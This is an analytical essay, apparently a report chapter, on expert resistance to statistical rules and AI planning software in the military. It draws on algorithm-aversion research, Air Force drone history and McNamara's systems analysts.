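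Statistical rules beat experts partly because experts are inconsistent. Suppose an air force forecasts trainee pilots' final marks from an aptitude test and a grade for their first flight, both out of 100. The two matter equally, so the rule gives each a weight of one half. An instructor also weights them equally on average, but his weights vary from trainee to trainee. He sometimes gives the test 80 percent of the weight because a good score impressed him, or gives the flight 80 percent because he remembers a bad landing.

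Trainees A and B both got 80 on the test and 40 for the flight. The rule forecasts 60 for each. The instructor, who happens to be thinking about A's test and B's landing, forecasts 72 for A and 48 for B. One trainee gets 65 and the other 55, for reasons that neither score reflects.

| | Forecasts for A and B | Error if A gets 65 and B gets 55 | Error if A gets 55 and B gets 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
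| Rule | 60 and 60 | 5 points each | 5 points each |
| Instructor | 72 and 48 | 7 points each | 17 points each |

The instructor's wavering has nothing to do with how the trainees turn out, so the two outcomes are equally likely and his average error is 12 points. He does worse than the rule even when he guesses the right order. The rule's squared error averages 25. The instructor's inconsistency adds 144, the square of the 12 points by which he strays from the rule, bringing his average to 169. To beat the rule, he would have to change the weights for reasons that affect the result.

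### The professor with the broken leg

Experts sometimes have good reason to reject a statistical rule. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

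A broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost certainly keeps the professor at home. Most of the exceptions that experts claim are less clear, such as an applicant's unusual drive. Suppose a rule is right in 80 cases out of 100, and two of its 20 mistakes involve exceptions as clear as a broken leg. An expert spots both, but also reverses the rule in 18 other cases that only seem exceptional. In all, he corrects about five mistakes and creates about 15 new ones, so his accuracy falls to about 71 percent. Overriding a rule helps only in cases where the rule is more likely to be wrong than right, and with a good rule such cases are rare.

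Meehl reviewed another study with a similar result, in which fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. When they knew the formula's forecast, they tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. But the weaker counsellors caught up with the good ones once they could use the formula.

Experts probably see too many exceptions to statistical rules because every case has unusual details, and it is easy to invent a reason why one of them matters. They also rarely find out when they were wrong to overrule the formula. A college that turns down an applicant the formula favoured never learns how the applicant would have done, and a general who rejects a plan never sees how it would have gone.

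Commanders can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss evidence that should change their plans. In September 1944 Major Brian Urquhart, a British intelligence officer, showed his superior aerial photographs of German tanks near Arnhem, where British paratroops were about to land. The photographs were close to a real "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies departing from a statistical rule. The operation went ahead, and an army doctor sent Urquhart home on sick leave.

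### Losing faith in the machine

None of this explains why people refuse a rule after seeing it do better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) studied this in five experiments with students and online workers. In the first, 361 people used information from business school students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

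People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts across the five experiments had seen the model do better. In two experiments on airline traffic, people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and seeing its results still made them less likely to bet on it. In all four experiments that tested this, people lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but in only one did they lose confidence in a person after seeing that person make larger mistakes.

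If officers react the same way, a trial period could harm the reputation of good planning software. Every campaign plan goes wrong somewhere, and staff officers might forgive a colonel for an error that would make them stop using the software.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts, even slightly, makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told people that a model's forecasts of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, but 76 percent did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, about 70 percent chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by 10, 5 or just 2 percentiles, compared with 47 percent of those who could change nothing. Those allowed 2 percentiles typically adjusted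 the forecasts by little more than one.

Designers of planning software could use this finding to win officers over. It also suggests how officers might end up with only nominal control and not resent it. A general who may move the start time by an hour and swap two brigades might feel that the plan is his, even though the software chose where to attack and why. However, the participants were forecasting strangers' test scores, and a general may want control over much more than 2 percent of a campaign.

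### Too sure of their own judgment

People who seem to distrust a model may instead be overconfident in their own judgment. In one of their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the right answer and others for forecasts within 5. People facing the looser standard chose the model less often. They trusted the model about as much as the others did, but they had more confidence in themselves. Armies often judge campaigns by a very loose standard, such as whether they were won, so generals may be confident in their own judgment for a similar reason.

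*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often prefer advice from algorithms to advice from people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They generally moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. But this preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's answer and their own.

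One of these experiments included 70 American national-security professionals, probably the closest group to senior officers in this research. They answered questions such as how likely Western countries were to impose sanctions over a cyber-attack. They relied less on the algorithm's advice than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. However, they also gave little weight to advice from people, so the experiment is better evidence that experts overrate their own judgment than that they dislike machines. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen similarly found in 1986 that people who knew more about a subject relied less on a helpful formula and did worse.

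### What patients, colleagues and juries think

An expert who trusts a rule may still avoid it for fear of looking incompetent. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow asked students, patients in a waiting room and medical students to read about a doctor who examined someone either with or without a computer aid. All three groups rated the unaided doctor highest for diagnostic ability, even when the aid came from a prestigious medical centre. A later study found that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person.

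Doctors also rate colleagues who use AI as less skilled. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, asked 276 clinicians to rate an imaginary doctor's clinical skill out of 7. They gave about 5.9 to a doctor who used no AI, 5.0 to one who used it to check a decision and 3.8 to one who relied mainly on it. A major who trusted the planning software might reasonably hide that from a promotion board.

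Once a machine has given its advice, fear of blame can make people reluctant to overrule it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. By the same logic, an officer may be reluctant to ask for a machine's plan but even more reluctant to overrule one already on file. If headquarters recorded every recommendation, the fear of blame that now slows the use of planning software could lead officers to approve whatever the software proposed.

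### "The kind of professional I am"

Thirty years after his book, Meehl listed the reasons colleagues still rejected its conclusion. Some did not know the evidence, some found it dehumanising to treat a patient as a set of numbers, and some feared for their jobs. He also named self-concept, the feeling that "this is the kind of professional I am", and thought a threat to it would trouble anyone, even if their income were safe. This is very close to what professional identity means for officers. Meehl noticed a resentment of computers in himself, too. He based his list on long acquaintance with the profession and did not measure how much each reason mattered. The resistance lasted. In a 2009 survey cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 31 percent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make predictions.

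The wine trade is a useful comparison because no patient's life or dignity is at stake. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did. The trade's reaction, according to a newspaper report they quote, was "somewhere between violent and hysterical". Injured pride is an obvious explanation, but money could also explain the reaction, since tasters earn their living from their opinions.

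The 2015 experiments offer a little direct evidence about status. People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people an algorithm would replace, but they warn that this compares two separate experiments. Overconfidence could equally explain the difference, since most people think better of their own forecasts than of a stranger's.

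There is good evidence that people overrate their own judgment and judge machines harshly for errors, and fairly good evidence that they fear looking incompetent. The evidence that people reject statistical rules because their status is threatened is weaker, mostly because few researchers have separated this cause from the others. Officers' reluctance could look like a defence of their identity and still be mainly overconfidence. The difference matters in practice because an honest record of an officer's own forecasts might reduce overconfidence but would probably hurt the officer's pride.

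### Doctors with a language model

Most of this research concerns simple formulas. Trials of language models with doctors are less conclusive. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only the usual sources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have dismissed good advice. They may also have prompted GPT-4 poorly, since they had to improvise their prompts while the researchers wrote theirs carefully.

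The next year Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment, and this time those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, roughly level with GPT-4 alone. Doctors can also trust a model too much. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in some of the advice a model gave doctors in Pakistan. Doctors who saw the flawed advice scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for those who saw only correct advice, although all of them had been trained to use AI. Evidently, members of a proud profession can still defer to a machine. All three trials used written cases and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how doctors would treat a current model in a busy ward.

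### Generals fight too few campaigns

An officer could fairly object that a general's decisions differ from an admissions tutor's. Colleges admit students every year and learn their grades within months. Major campaigns are rare, it is often unclear why one succeeded, and the enemy changes its methods in response. There would therefore be little useful data on which to base a formula.

These conditions also make it hard for generals to become good at planning campaigns. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of expert judgment, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied and admired the intuition of fire commanders, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust it. The surroundings must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with good feedback. A captain who has run a hundred exercises against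 a live opponent may meet both requirements. A general planning a second major campaign can hardly meet either, so officers' claim to skill is weakest at the senior level, where their profession honours it most.

An army also can't easily tell from results which generals are good. Suppose one general would win 60 percent of campaigns and another only half. By the usual statistical standards, each would have to fight nearly 400 campaigns before anyone could tell them apart. Staffs can learn more by reviewing the individual decisions in a war, but they know the outcome when they do so, and it is bound to colour their view.

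An adapting enemy can exploit a general's habits just as it can exploit a fixed rule. The wavering that made the instructor a poor forecaster would also make him hard to predict. But a machine can probably vary its choices at random better than he can, because people who try to be random tend to fall into patterns.

Meehl's results apply best to the parts of a campaign that recur, such as how fast a column moves or how many vehicles break down. They may also apply to some softer judgments. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of electroshock therapy in which a scale combined 30 ratings of each patient, many of them vague impressions, using weights chosen by judgment. The scale predicted about 81 percent of outcomes correctly, and the psychiatrists about 45 percent. Officers could likewise rate an enemy's morale or the difficulty of a river crossing and use a fixed rule to combine the ratings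 into a forecast.

But the 136 studies were about forecasts, and a campaign plan also has to be invented. No formula of the kind Meehl studied would have proposed landing at Inchon. A language model might, but language models have no comparable record of success. Nobody knows yet whether they plan as well as officers do, so a general who refuses to let one choose a campaign plan can't be accused of algorithm aversion.

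While nobody knows whether officers or machines plan better, the officers who already do the planning will tend to keep the job. A rival's victory with AI would put pressure on them, but by the arithmetic above, one campaign is very weak evidence of who plans better. If an army had refused planning software because war offers too few cases to judge by, one more case would be no good reason to change its mind.

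## Fighter pilots and the standing of drone crews

The US Air Force's record with drones since the 1990s is a rough test of whether a profession's ranking of its own members slows a technology that upsets that ranking. Pilots decided how much the service wanted aircraft with no pilot on board. Nobody has yet seen generals face the comparable choice between their own campaign plans and a machine's better ones.

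### A service run by pilots

American airmen spent decades arguing that only flyers understood air war. A 1920 act gave them part of what they wanted by requiring that flying units be commanded by flying officers, and in 1947 they got a separate service, the Air Force. Every Air Force chief of staff has been a pilot. Bomber pilots held most of the top posts early in the Cold War, when the service's main task was nuclear attack, and fighter pilots gradually displaced them between the 1960s and the early 1980s.

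This ranking depends on danger as well as skill. A fighter squadron's commander flies with the squadron and shares its risks, while a drone pilot may sit in Nevada and fly an aircraft over Afghanistan by satellite link. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some in the Air Force looked down on flying drones. According to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), officials thought this was partly because the pilot is not in the aircraft.

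### From one patrol to sixty-five

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA in 1992, later recalled that the Air Force had refused that year to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft (CNAS, *The Problem with Culture (Ours)*, 2008). The Predator, a slow propeller-driven surveillance drone, flew over Bosnia in 1995 anyway, and the Air Force soon took it over. In 2001 the service still maintained only one round-the-clock drone patrol.

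In April 2008 Gates, by then defense secretary, told officers at the Air War College that getting more surveillance aircraft to the troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth", and he set up a task force to find more. Three days later he said he had meant the bureaucracy of all the services, FlightGlobal reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the speech had not singled out the Air Force. That June Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff, officially over lapses in handling nuclear weapons. The new chief, Norton Schwartz, had flown transport and special-operations aircraft rather than fighters or bombers.

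GAO counted 10 patrols in 2006, 28 in 2008 and 65 in 2013. The growth began before Gates's speech, because commanders in the field wanted more patrols than the Air Force had planned. Civilian orders then kept it going. In 2010 the defense secretary told the Air Force to pay for 65 patrols by 2013, and the Pentagon's Joint Staff sometimes overruled the service when it tried to turn down commanders' requests.

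Some of those refusals had more to do with a shortage of pilots than with pride. The Air Force had calculated that each patrol needed ten pilots, and it usually had between seven and eight and a half. The early neglect may also have had a sound military reason, since a slow drone is an easy target for a country with good air defences. The war with Iran in 2026 supports this worry, and the Air Force has lost at least 45 Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, in the Middle East, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. But an officer who dismissed drones in 1992 because they were easy to shoot down would have missed how useful they could be despite such losses. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the chief of staff and a fighter pilot, told Congress that the Reaper had been the war's "most valuable player" and had made far more strikes than any other aircraft.

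### The pilots whom squadrons could spare

Until 2010 the Air Force took all its drone pilots from crewed aircraft. The Army and Marine Corps let enlisted personnel fly drones, but the Air Force insisted on officers, on the grounds that drones fly in complex airspace and sometimes fire missiles. It also calls drones "remotely piloted aircraft", while the Pentagon calls them "unmanned". The Air Force later let some enlisted airmen fly the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. Although pilots had looked down on drone work, the Air Force was slow to let anyone else do it.

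Squadron commanders chose which pilots to send to drone units, and mostly gave up the weaker ones. According to an Air Force document that GAO quotes, "lower quality pilots are generally sent to RPA squadrons" (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft). From 2006 to 2013, drone pilots did worse than the average for pilots of crewed aircraft on 21 of 24 promotion boards, and worse than every other career field on nine of them. The Air Force blamed weaker candidates with fewer advanced degrees and less time at staff schools. But it never tested whether flying drones itself hurt an officer's chances, so nobody can say how much was prejudice on the boards. Even if the boards were fair, the low standing of drone work contributed to these results earlier, when commanders decided which pilots they could spare.

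Overwork added to drone crews' problems. In Air Force medical studies, more than 57 percent of drone personnel who responded worked over 50 hours a week. Many pilots expected to return to their old aircraft after three or four years, but the Air Force froze their transfers and kept some flying drones for more than six. For years at a time, they fought a war by day or night and drove home afterwards. Pilots in eight of GAO's ten discussion groups still found the work rewarding, but they had little time for the schools and degrees that lead to promotion. In 2013 the Air Force wanted 179 recruits for its new drone pilot career and got 110.

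GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the shortage had continued, with the Air Force having fewer drone crew members than authorised since 2016. In 2017 the chief of staff approved a policy to give units regular time away from combat, but it was not due to take full effect until 2024. Pilots in seven of the ten earlier groups had expected the service to have trouble keeping people. In 2020 GAO thought the career was still too new to predict how many pilots would leave.

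Drone pilots' promotion rates did improve, with help from Air Force leadership. From 2008 the Air Force secretary told promotion boards to consider drone pilots' contribution and the demands that had interrupted their careers, and in 2012 the service reserved 46 places for them at its schools. By 2014, 94 percent of eligible drone pilots were promoted to major, the same share as fighter pilots, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019). In 2017, 75 percent were promoted to lieutenant colonel, compared with 83 percent of fighter pilots and 72 percent of transport and tanker pilots.

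Drone pilots still lagged in promotion to colonel. In 2016, one of five eligible drone pilots was promoted, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots. At the fighter pilots' rate, five officers would do that badly about one time in 15, so one year's result is weak evidence. GAO found a gap from 2013 to 2017, but there were fewer than ten drone candidates each year. The separate drone career was also too new to have produced colonels, so these officers had started in crewed aircraft, and their old squadrons may have been glad to lose some of them.

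Staff jobs are perhaps better evidence, because the Air Force uses them to prepare officers for its highest posts. In 2018 it set aside 83 such jobs for drone pilots, equal to 3.5 percent of all the drone pilots it needed, and 330 for fighter pilots, equal to 8.4 percent of the fighter pilots it needed. The Air Force attributed the small number for drone pilots to the newness of the career, which is a fair point. Career drone pilots could not earn the top rating, command pilot, until 2025, according to Creech Air Force Base's *18X hits major milestone*, and the rating requires at least 15 years' service. An officer who started flying drones in 2010 would not normally become a general before the mid-2030s, so the absence of career drone pilots from the top ranks is not yet evidence against the fighter pilots.

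### A medal above the Purple Heart

In February 2013 Leon Panetta, Gates's successor, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone pilots and cyber specialists whose work away from the battlefield had an extraordinary effect on combat. He ranked it above the Bronze Star for valour and the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. The head of the country's largest veterans' organisation called the ranking "wholly inappropriate", according to The American Legion's *Distinguished Warfare Medal cancelled*. AFP reported in *Pentagon calls off new medal for drone cyber warriors* (2013) that serving troops were angry too.

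Chuck Hagel, who became defense secretary that month, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review the Distinguished Warfare Medal. On their advice, he cancelled it in April and promised a small device to pin on existing medals instead (Garamone, 2013, *Hagel eliminates Distinguished Warfare Medal*). His memorandum reserved combat medals for those who "incur the physical risk and hardship of combat" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Distinguished Warfare Medal Eliminated*).

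The critics objected to the medal's rank, and cancelling the medal did not reduce the use of drones, which reached 65 patrols in the same year. Many critics were also veterans of other services, who had no flying job to lose. Their protest is therefore good evidence that military people honour danger above results, but not that fighter pilots were protecting their careers.

### What controllers on the ground preferred

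In 2014 and 2015 the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground. The respondents preferred a crewed aircraft overhead when troops were under fire. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), Macdonald and Schneider treated this preference as a problem of trust. Some people had described drone pilots to them as "coffee-drinking gamers" who were too far away to feel anything for the soldiers below.

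The preference may have been a sensible judgment of performance. A drone pilot sees a sharp but narrow picture, as if through a soda straw, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around. CNAS (2018) argued that better drones could solve much of the problem. A reply in War on the Rocks objected that the data were three or four years old and that drone crews had been earning the troops' trust. Another reply there complained that Macdonald and Schneider had not said how many respondents had ever called in a strike from a drone. The omission weakens the survey as evidence about drones, but it makes prejudice more likely, because people who had never worked with drone crews could only have been going by reputation.

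Macdonald and Schneider still thought that emotion played a part. To separate emotion from performance, researchers would have to offer controllers a drone with as wide a view as a fighter's. The controllers were not pilots and drones did not threaten their jobs, so if they did look down on drone crews, they had picked up the attitude without sharing the fighter pilots' self-interest.

### A fighter pilot with a robot wingman

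The Air Force plans to buy about 1,000 "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters, and wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 pilot directed one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight in October 2026. The pilot gave broad commands, and software on the drone determined how to carry them out. Trevithick (2026) reports in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that F-22 pilots will be the first to command these aircraft from the air. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* explains that higher-level tactical decisions stay with the crewed aircraft under this arrangement.

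The fighter pilot therefore gains a subordinate, the settlement that Abbott's theory suggests a strong profession would seek. The Air Force has classed the new drones as fighters, a first for an uncrewed aircraft, and has asked for nearly a billion dollars to start buying them in fiscal 2027. Wilsbach calls them essential, and the resistance has come from the House of Representatives, which voted to cut their research funding by nearly $137 million, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

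Drone crews may benefit less than fighter pilots from Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The first CCA unit will need roughly a tenth of the staff of a traditional drone squadron, a spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’*. Better software explains part of the reduction, but work that a drone pilot used to do from the ground is also moving into the fighter cockpit.

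Commanding the drones from a fighter cockpit makes technical sense, because a short radio link between nearby aircraft is harder to jam than a satellite link to Nevada. But the cockpit may be a poor place for command. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that operators already have more to think about than they can handle, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. *A Rulebook for Surprises*, written by a test pilot for War on the Rocks, mentions that someone on the ground or aboard a tanker could command the drones instead. If that worked better and the Air Force still insisted on fighter pilots, status would be the more likely explanation.

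The same test pilot compares the new job to handling a dog. Flight manuals treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, but this software may behave unexpectedly because it has found a better answer. He warns that without guidance on telling faults from better answers, operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand. A general given a strange plan drafted by a machine would have the same difficulty.

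### Why planning may be harder to give up

Demand from the field and orders from civilian leaders pushed the Air Force to use drones on a large scale. Pilots' attitudes probably delayed this, though nobody can say by how many years. Orders also helped close the promotion gap for drone crews in the middle ranks, but did much less for their prestige. An army could likewise come to rely on planning software while still looking down on the officers who use it.

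Drones mostly added to what the Air Force did. Between 2013 and 2018 it raised its requirement for drone pilots by 76 percent and still needed about 3,950 fighter pilots. By contrast, a campaign has only one plan, so adopting a machine's plan means setting aside the general's. Predators and Reapers also left the important decisions with people. An officer who fired a missile from Nevada was no longer in a cockpit or in danger, but still had to judge, with others, whether to fire.

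Outsiders could also see whether the Air Force was complying, because soldiers in Afghanistan knew when they had no drone overhead and Gates could count the patrols. By contrast, the main user of a campaign plan is the commander, whose judgment the software would replace. No similar count would show whether a headquarters was taking the software's plans seriously.

The generals who accepted drones could approve 65 patrols without giving up any of their own work, since most of them had moved from the cockpit to a desk years before. Planning software would take over part of what generals do now, so they have more reason to resist it than they had to resist the Predator. But they may get less help from outside the military. Veterans fought for the honour due to people who had risked their lives, and they might not do the same for a general's right to draw up the plan.

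## McNamara's analysts against the generals in the 1960s

In January 1961 Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to become US defense secretary. He brought in young civilian analysts, soon nicknamed the "whiz kids", whose calculations helped him decide which weapons the services should buy and how many. Economists in their thirties argued against officers who had commanded in the Second World War, and often won. These disputes are the closest precedent for a contest between military judgment and formal calculation, although they were much more about what to buy than how to fight.

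### How the analysts compared weapons

*Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013), an official Pentagon history, describes the problem as McNamara saw it. Officers planned by mission and weapon, while civilians budgeted by categories such as personnel, procurement and construction. This made it hard to see how much the country was spending on a mission such as nuclear retaliation, which Air Force bombers and missiles shared with Navy submarines. McNamara's comptroller, Charles Hitch, introduced programme budgeting, which groups spending by purpose, whichever service does the work, and projects it several years ahead. Hitch came from RAND, a research institute that the Air Force had set up.

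McNamara's analysts used systems analysis to choose between weapons that served the same purpose. Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, described it as rigorous and preferably quantitative thinking about what a course of action gains and uses up. The analysts listed the alternatives, estimated each one's lifetime cost, including training and maintenance, and compared how well each would do the job. In 1961 they calculated that the price of 45 more B-52 bombers would buy either 250 Minuteman missiles in protected silos or six submarines carrying 16 Polaris missiles each.

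Alain Enthoven, who ran the Office of Systems Analysis from 1965, and his colleague Wayne Smith defended the method in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). One of their examples asks how many nuclear warheads the United States had to be able to deliver after a Soviet attack. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives their estimates for warheads equivalent to one megaton each:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
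|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second 100 | 6 points | 13 points |

McNamara had decided that a threat to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would deter an attack. A hundred warheads would meet the industrial target but not the population target, and two hundred would just meet both. Each warhead after that would destroy less than the one before, because the most valuable targets would already have been destroyed.

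The United States needed far more than 200 warheads to be sure of delivering 200. Suppose that half of its missiles survived the Soviet attack, 80 percent of those worked and 80 percent of the rest got through. About a third of the original force would reach its targets, so the country would need 625 missiles with one such warhead each. If only a quarter survived the attack, it would need 1,250. (These percentages are invented, but the analysts did make optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions of this kind.)

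The calculation could not show how much destruction would deter the Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith called the 20 to 25 percent figure a judgment that the secretary of defense made and the president and Congress accepted. If McNamara had settled on 15 percent, half as many delivered warheads would have been enough. His analysts had used arithmetic in place of the generals' judgment about the size of the force, but that arithmetic depended on a civilian's judgment about the enemy.

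### What the officers and the analysts argued

General Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, said he was "profoundly apprehensive" of the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual. He doubted that such people had the worldliness or motivation to stand up to the Soviet Union. Other officers argued that doctrine drawn from experience should decide what the services bought, and that the analysts' numbers left out the effect on human lives. A crew's behaviour under fire is also hard to quantify. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built the Navy's nuclear submarine force, told Congress in 1968 that the analysts' studies read like "the rules of a game of classroom logic".

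The analysts replied that experience was little help with a kind of war that nobody had fought. In a well-known story, Enthoven told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. This was a fair point about a nuclear exchange, but it would have been a poor one about infantry or tank warfare, which many of the officers had experienced.

The analysts also thought the services gave advice that served their own budgets. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Enthoven said the game was to tell Congress a weapon would cost a billion dollars when you knew it would cost ten billion. He compared admirals to doctors, who also say their work is too important for cost to be considered. He thought officers were no less intelligent than other professionals, but that a man who had spent his life on bombers would probably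 want more bombers.

In 1961 McNamara let the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, make the first proposal for the country's nuclear forces. They disagreed about how many to buy of every major weapon. He asked them to reconsider, and they sent back the same split views. He circulated a plan by Hitch's analysts only after that.

Enthoven believed that civilian analysts were more objective than officers because they had no position to promote and no military career to protect. But the analysts had to please McNamara, and Poole writes that by 1967 and 1968 many of the memoranda they drafted for the president looked to military leaders like justifications for force levels that McNamara's office had already chosen.

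Much of the quarrel was over who would do the analysis. As Air & Space Forces Magazine complained, the services had been collecting and using such facts for years, and the Air Force's institute had pioneered the method. Poole thinks systems analysis provoked controversy mainly because McNamara used it to move decisions from the services to his office. Officers who had accepted RAND's advice in private objected when the same people advised their superior. Admiral David McDonald, then head of the Navy, learned not to mention experience to certain civilians because "that just made you parochial".

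### The bomber that lost

The Air Force wanted the B-70 to fly at three times the speed of sound and bomb from above 70,000 feet. In 1958 it expected 250 of them to cost $6.4 billion. President Eisenhower doubted that the country needed a new bomber once it had intercontinental missiles, so the dispute began before McNamara's analysts arrived.

Enthoven argued that bombers sat on a small number of bases where Soviet missiles could destroy them, which might invite an attack. Missiles in submarines or scattered silos were more likely to survive. The Air Force replied that it could launch a bomber on warning and call it back if the alarm was false. Enthoven answered that the Air Force had to launch on warning because bombers were so vulnerable on the ground. He also thought that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could shoot the B-70 down.

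In March 1961 President Kennedy cut the B-70 bomber programme to a few prototypes. The House Armed Services Committee tried to order the administration to spend $491 million on the aircraft in the next budget, but Kennedy persuaded its chairman to change the wording to "authorize" the money instead. McNamara suspected the Air Force would start equipping the factory for full production anyway, so he had an official inspect the California plant every three months. The Air Force ended up with two aircraft, one of which crashed in 1966.

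The military was divided over the bomber, so this was not a clear victory for calculation over military judgment. Among the Joint Chiefs, only General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force wanted a full programme. The others had their own weapons to pay for. The aircraft also had serious technical problems, including leaking fuel tanks and a three-quarter-inch mismatch between the wings and the body. McNamara would probably have found it much harder to stop a working bomber that all the chiefs supported.

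The analysts were less convincing about bombers in general because they were comparing weapons for nuclear retaliation, and such a comparison can miss a weapon's value in other missions. The older B-52 proved very useful in Vietnam, where a Minuteman was no use. That does not justify the B-70, which was poorly suited to a war over jungle.

### The aircraft for two services

McNamara did worse with the TFX, later called the F-111. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly fast at low level to strike distant targets, while the Navy wanted one that could circle near a carrier and shoot down attackers at long range. McNamara ordered a single design for both, to save money through shared parts. His time at Ford had given him reason to believe in small variations on one product. In 1957 his division sold a Fairlane 17 inches longer than the standard model, with more accessories, for only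 $15 more.

In 1962 McNamara gave the contract for the TFX fighter to General Dynamics, although the officers who assessed the bids had preferred Boeing's. He said that General Dynamics' Air Force and Navy versions had more in common than Boeing's, and that Boeing's cost estimates were unrealistic. Federal auditors found that he had judged the costs by his own rough estimate, without an independent study. The Navy's version grew too heavy to operate comfortably from carriers, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968. The Air Force flew its version into the 1990s.

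Navy officers had warned that one aircraft could not do both jobs, and their experience seems to have been a better guide here than the civilians' judgment. But the officers were not neutral, because they wanted an aircraft of their own, and Poole describes the Navy as having scuttled its version. The TFX is also an imperfect test of systems analysis, because McNamara overruled expert officers on a hunch about costs, and his analysts accused generals of roughly the same thing.

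Sharing an aircraft was not always a mistake. McNamara's office also pushed the Air Force to buy the Navy's F-4 Phantom, which was already flying and setting records, and it became the Air Force's main fighter. (The early Air Force version had no gun, and its missiles were often useless in the swirling dogfights over North Vietnam.)

The analysts also made errors. In 1965 they recommended the A-7, a light attack aircraft, to the Air Force partly because the manufacturer said it would cost $1.4 million, less than a Phantom. By 1972 the A-7 cost more than $3 million, while a new Phantom cost $2.4 million. Some of the A-7's price increase, however, came from a stronger engine and other equipment the Air Force had added.

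Enthoven's office made a more serious error about the size of the forces. It calculated that the planned number of divisions, fighter wings and carriers was enough to fight in Southeast Asia, reinforce Europe and handle a small crisis elsewhere at the same time. The Joint Chiefs disputed this. In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and a week later the communists attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. The reserve at home was then one airborne division, one and a third Marine divisions with their aircraft, and 12 fighter squadrons, eight of which had aircraft that McNamara called "cats and dogs". Enthoven has since criticised the military for counting Soviet divisions instead of the men and guns in them, but his own office seems to have made a similar mistake about American forces.

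### Who did the counting in Vietnam

Many people remember Vietnam as a war that McNamara's systems analysts ran and lost. McNamara encouraged this view, for example by saying in 1962 that every quantitative measurement showed the United States was winning. The Americans did collect many statistics. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so his headquarters counted bodies. From 1967, American advisers graded the security of thousands of hamlets every month.

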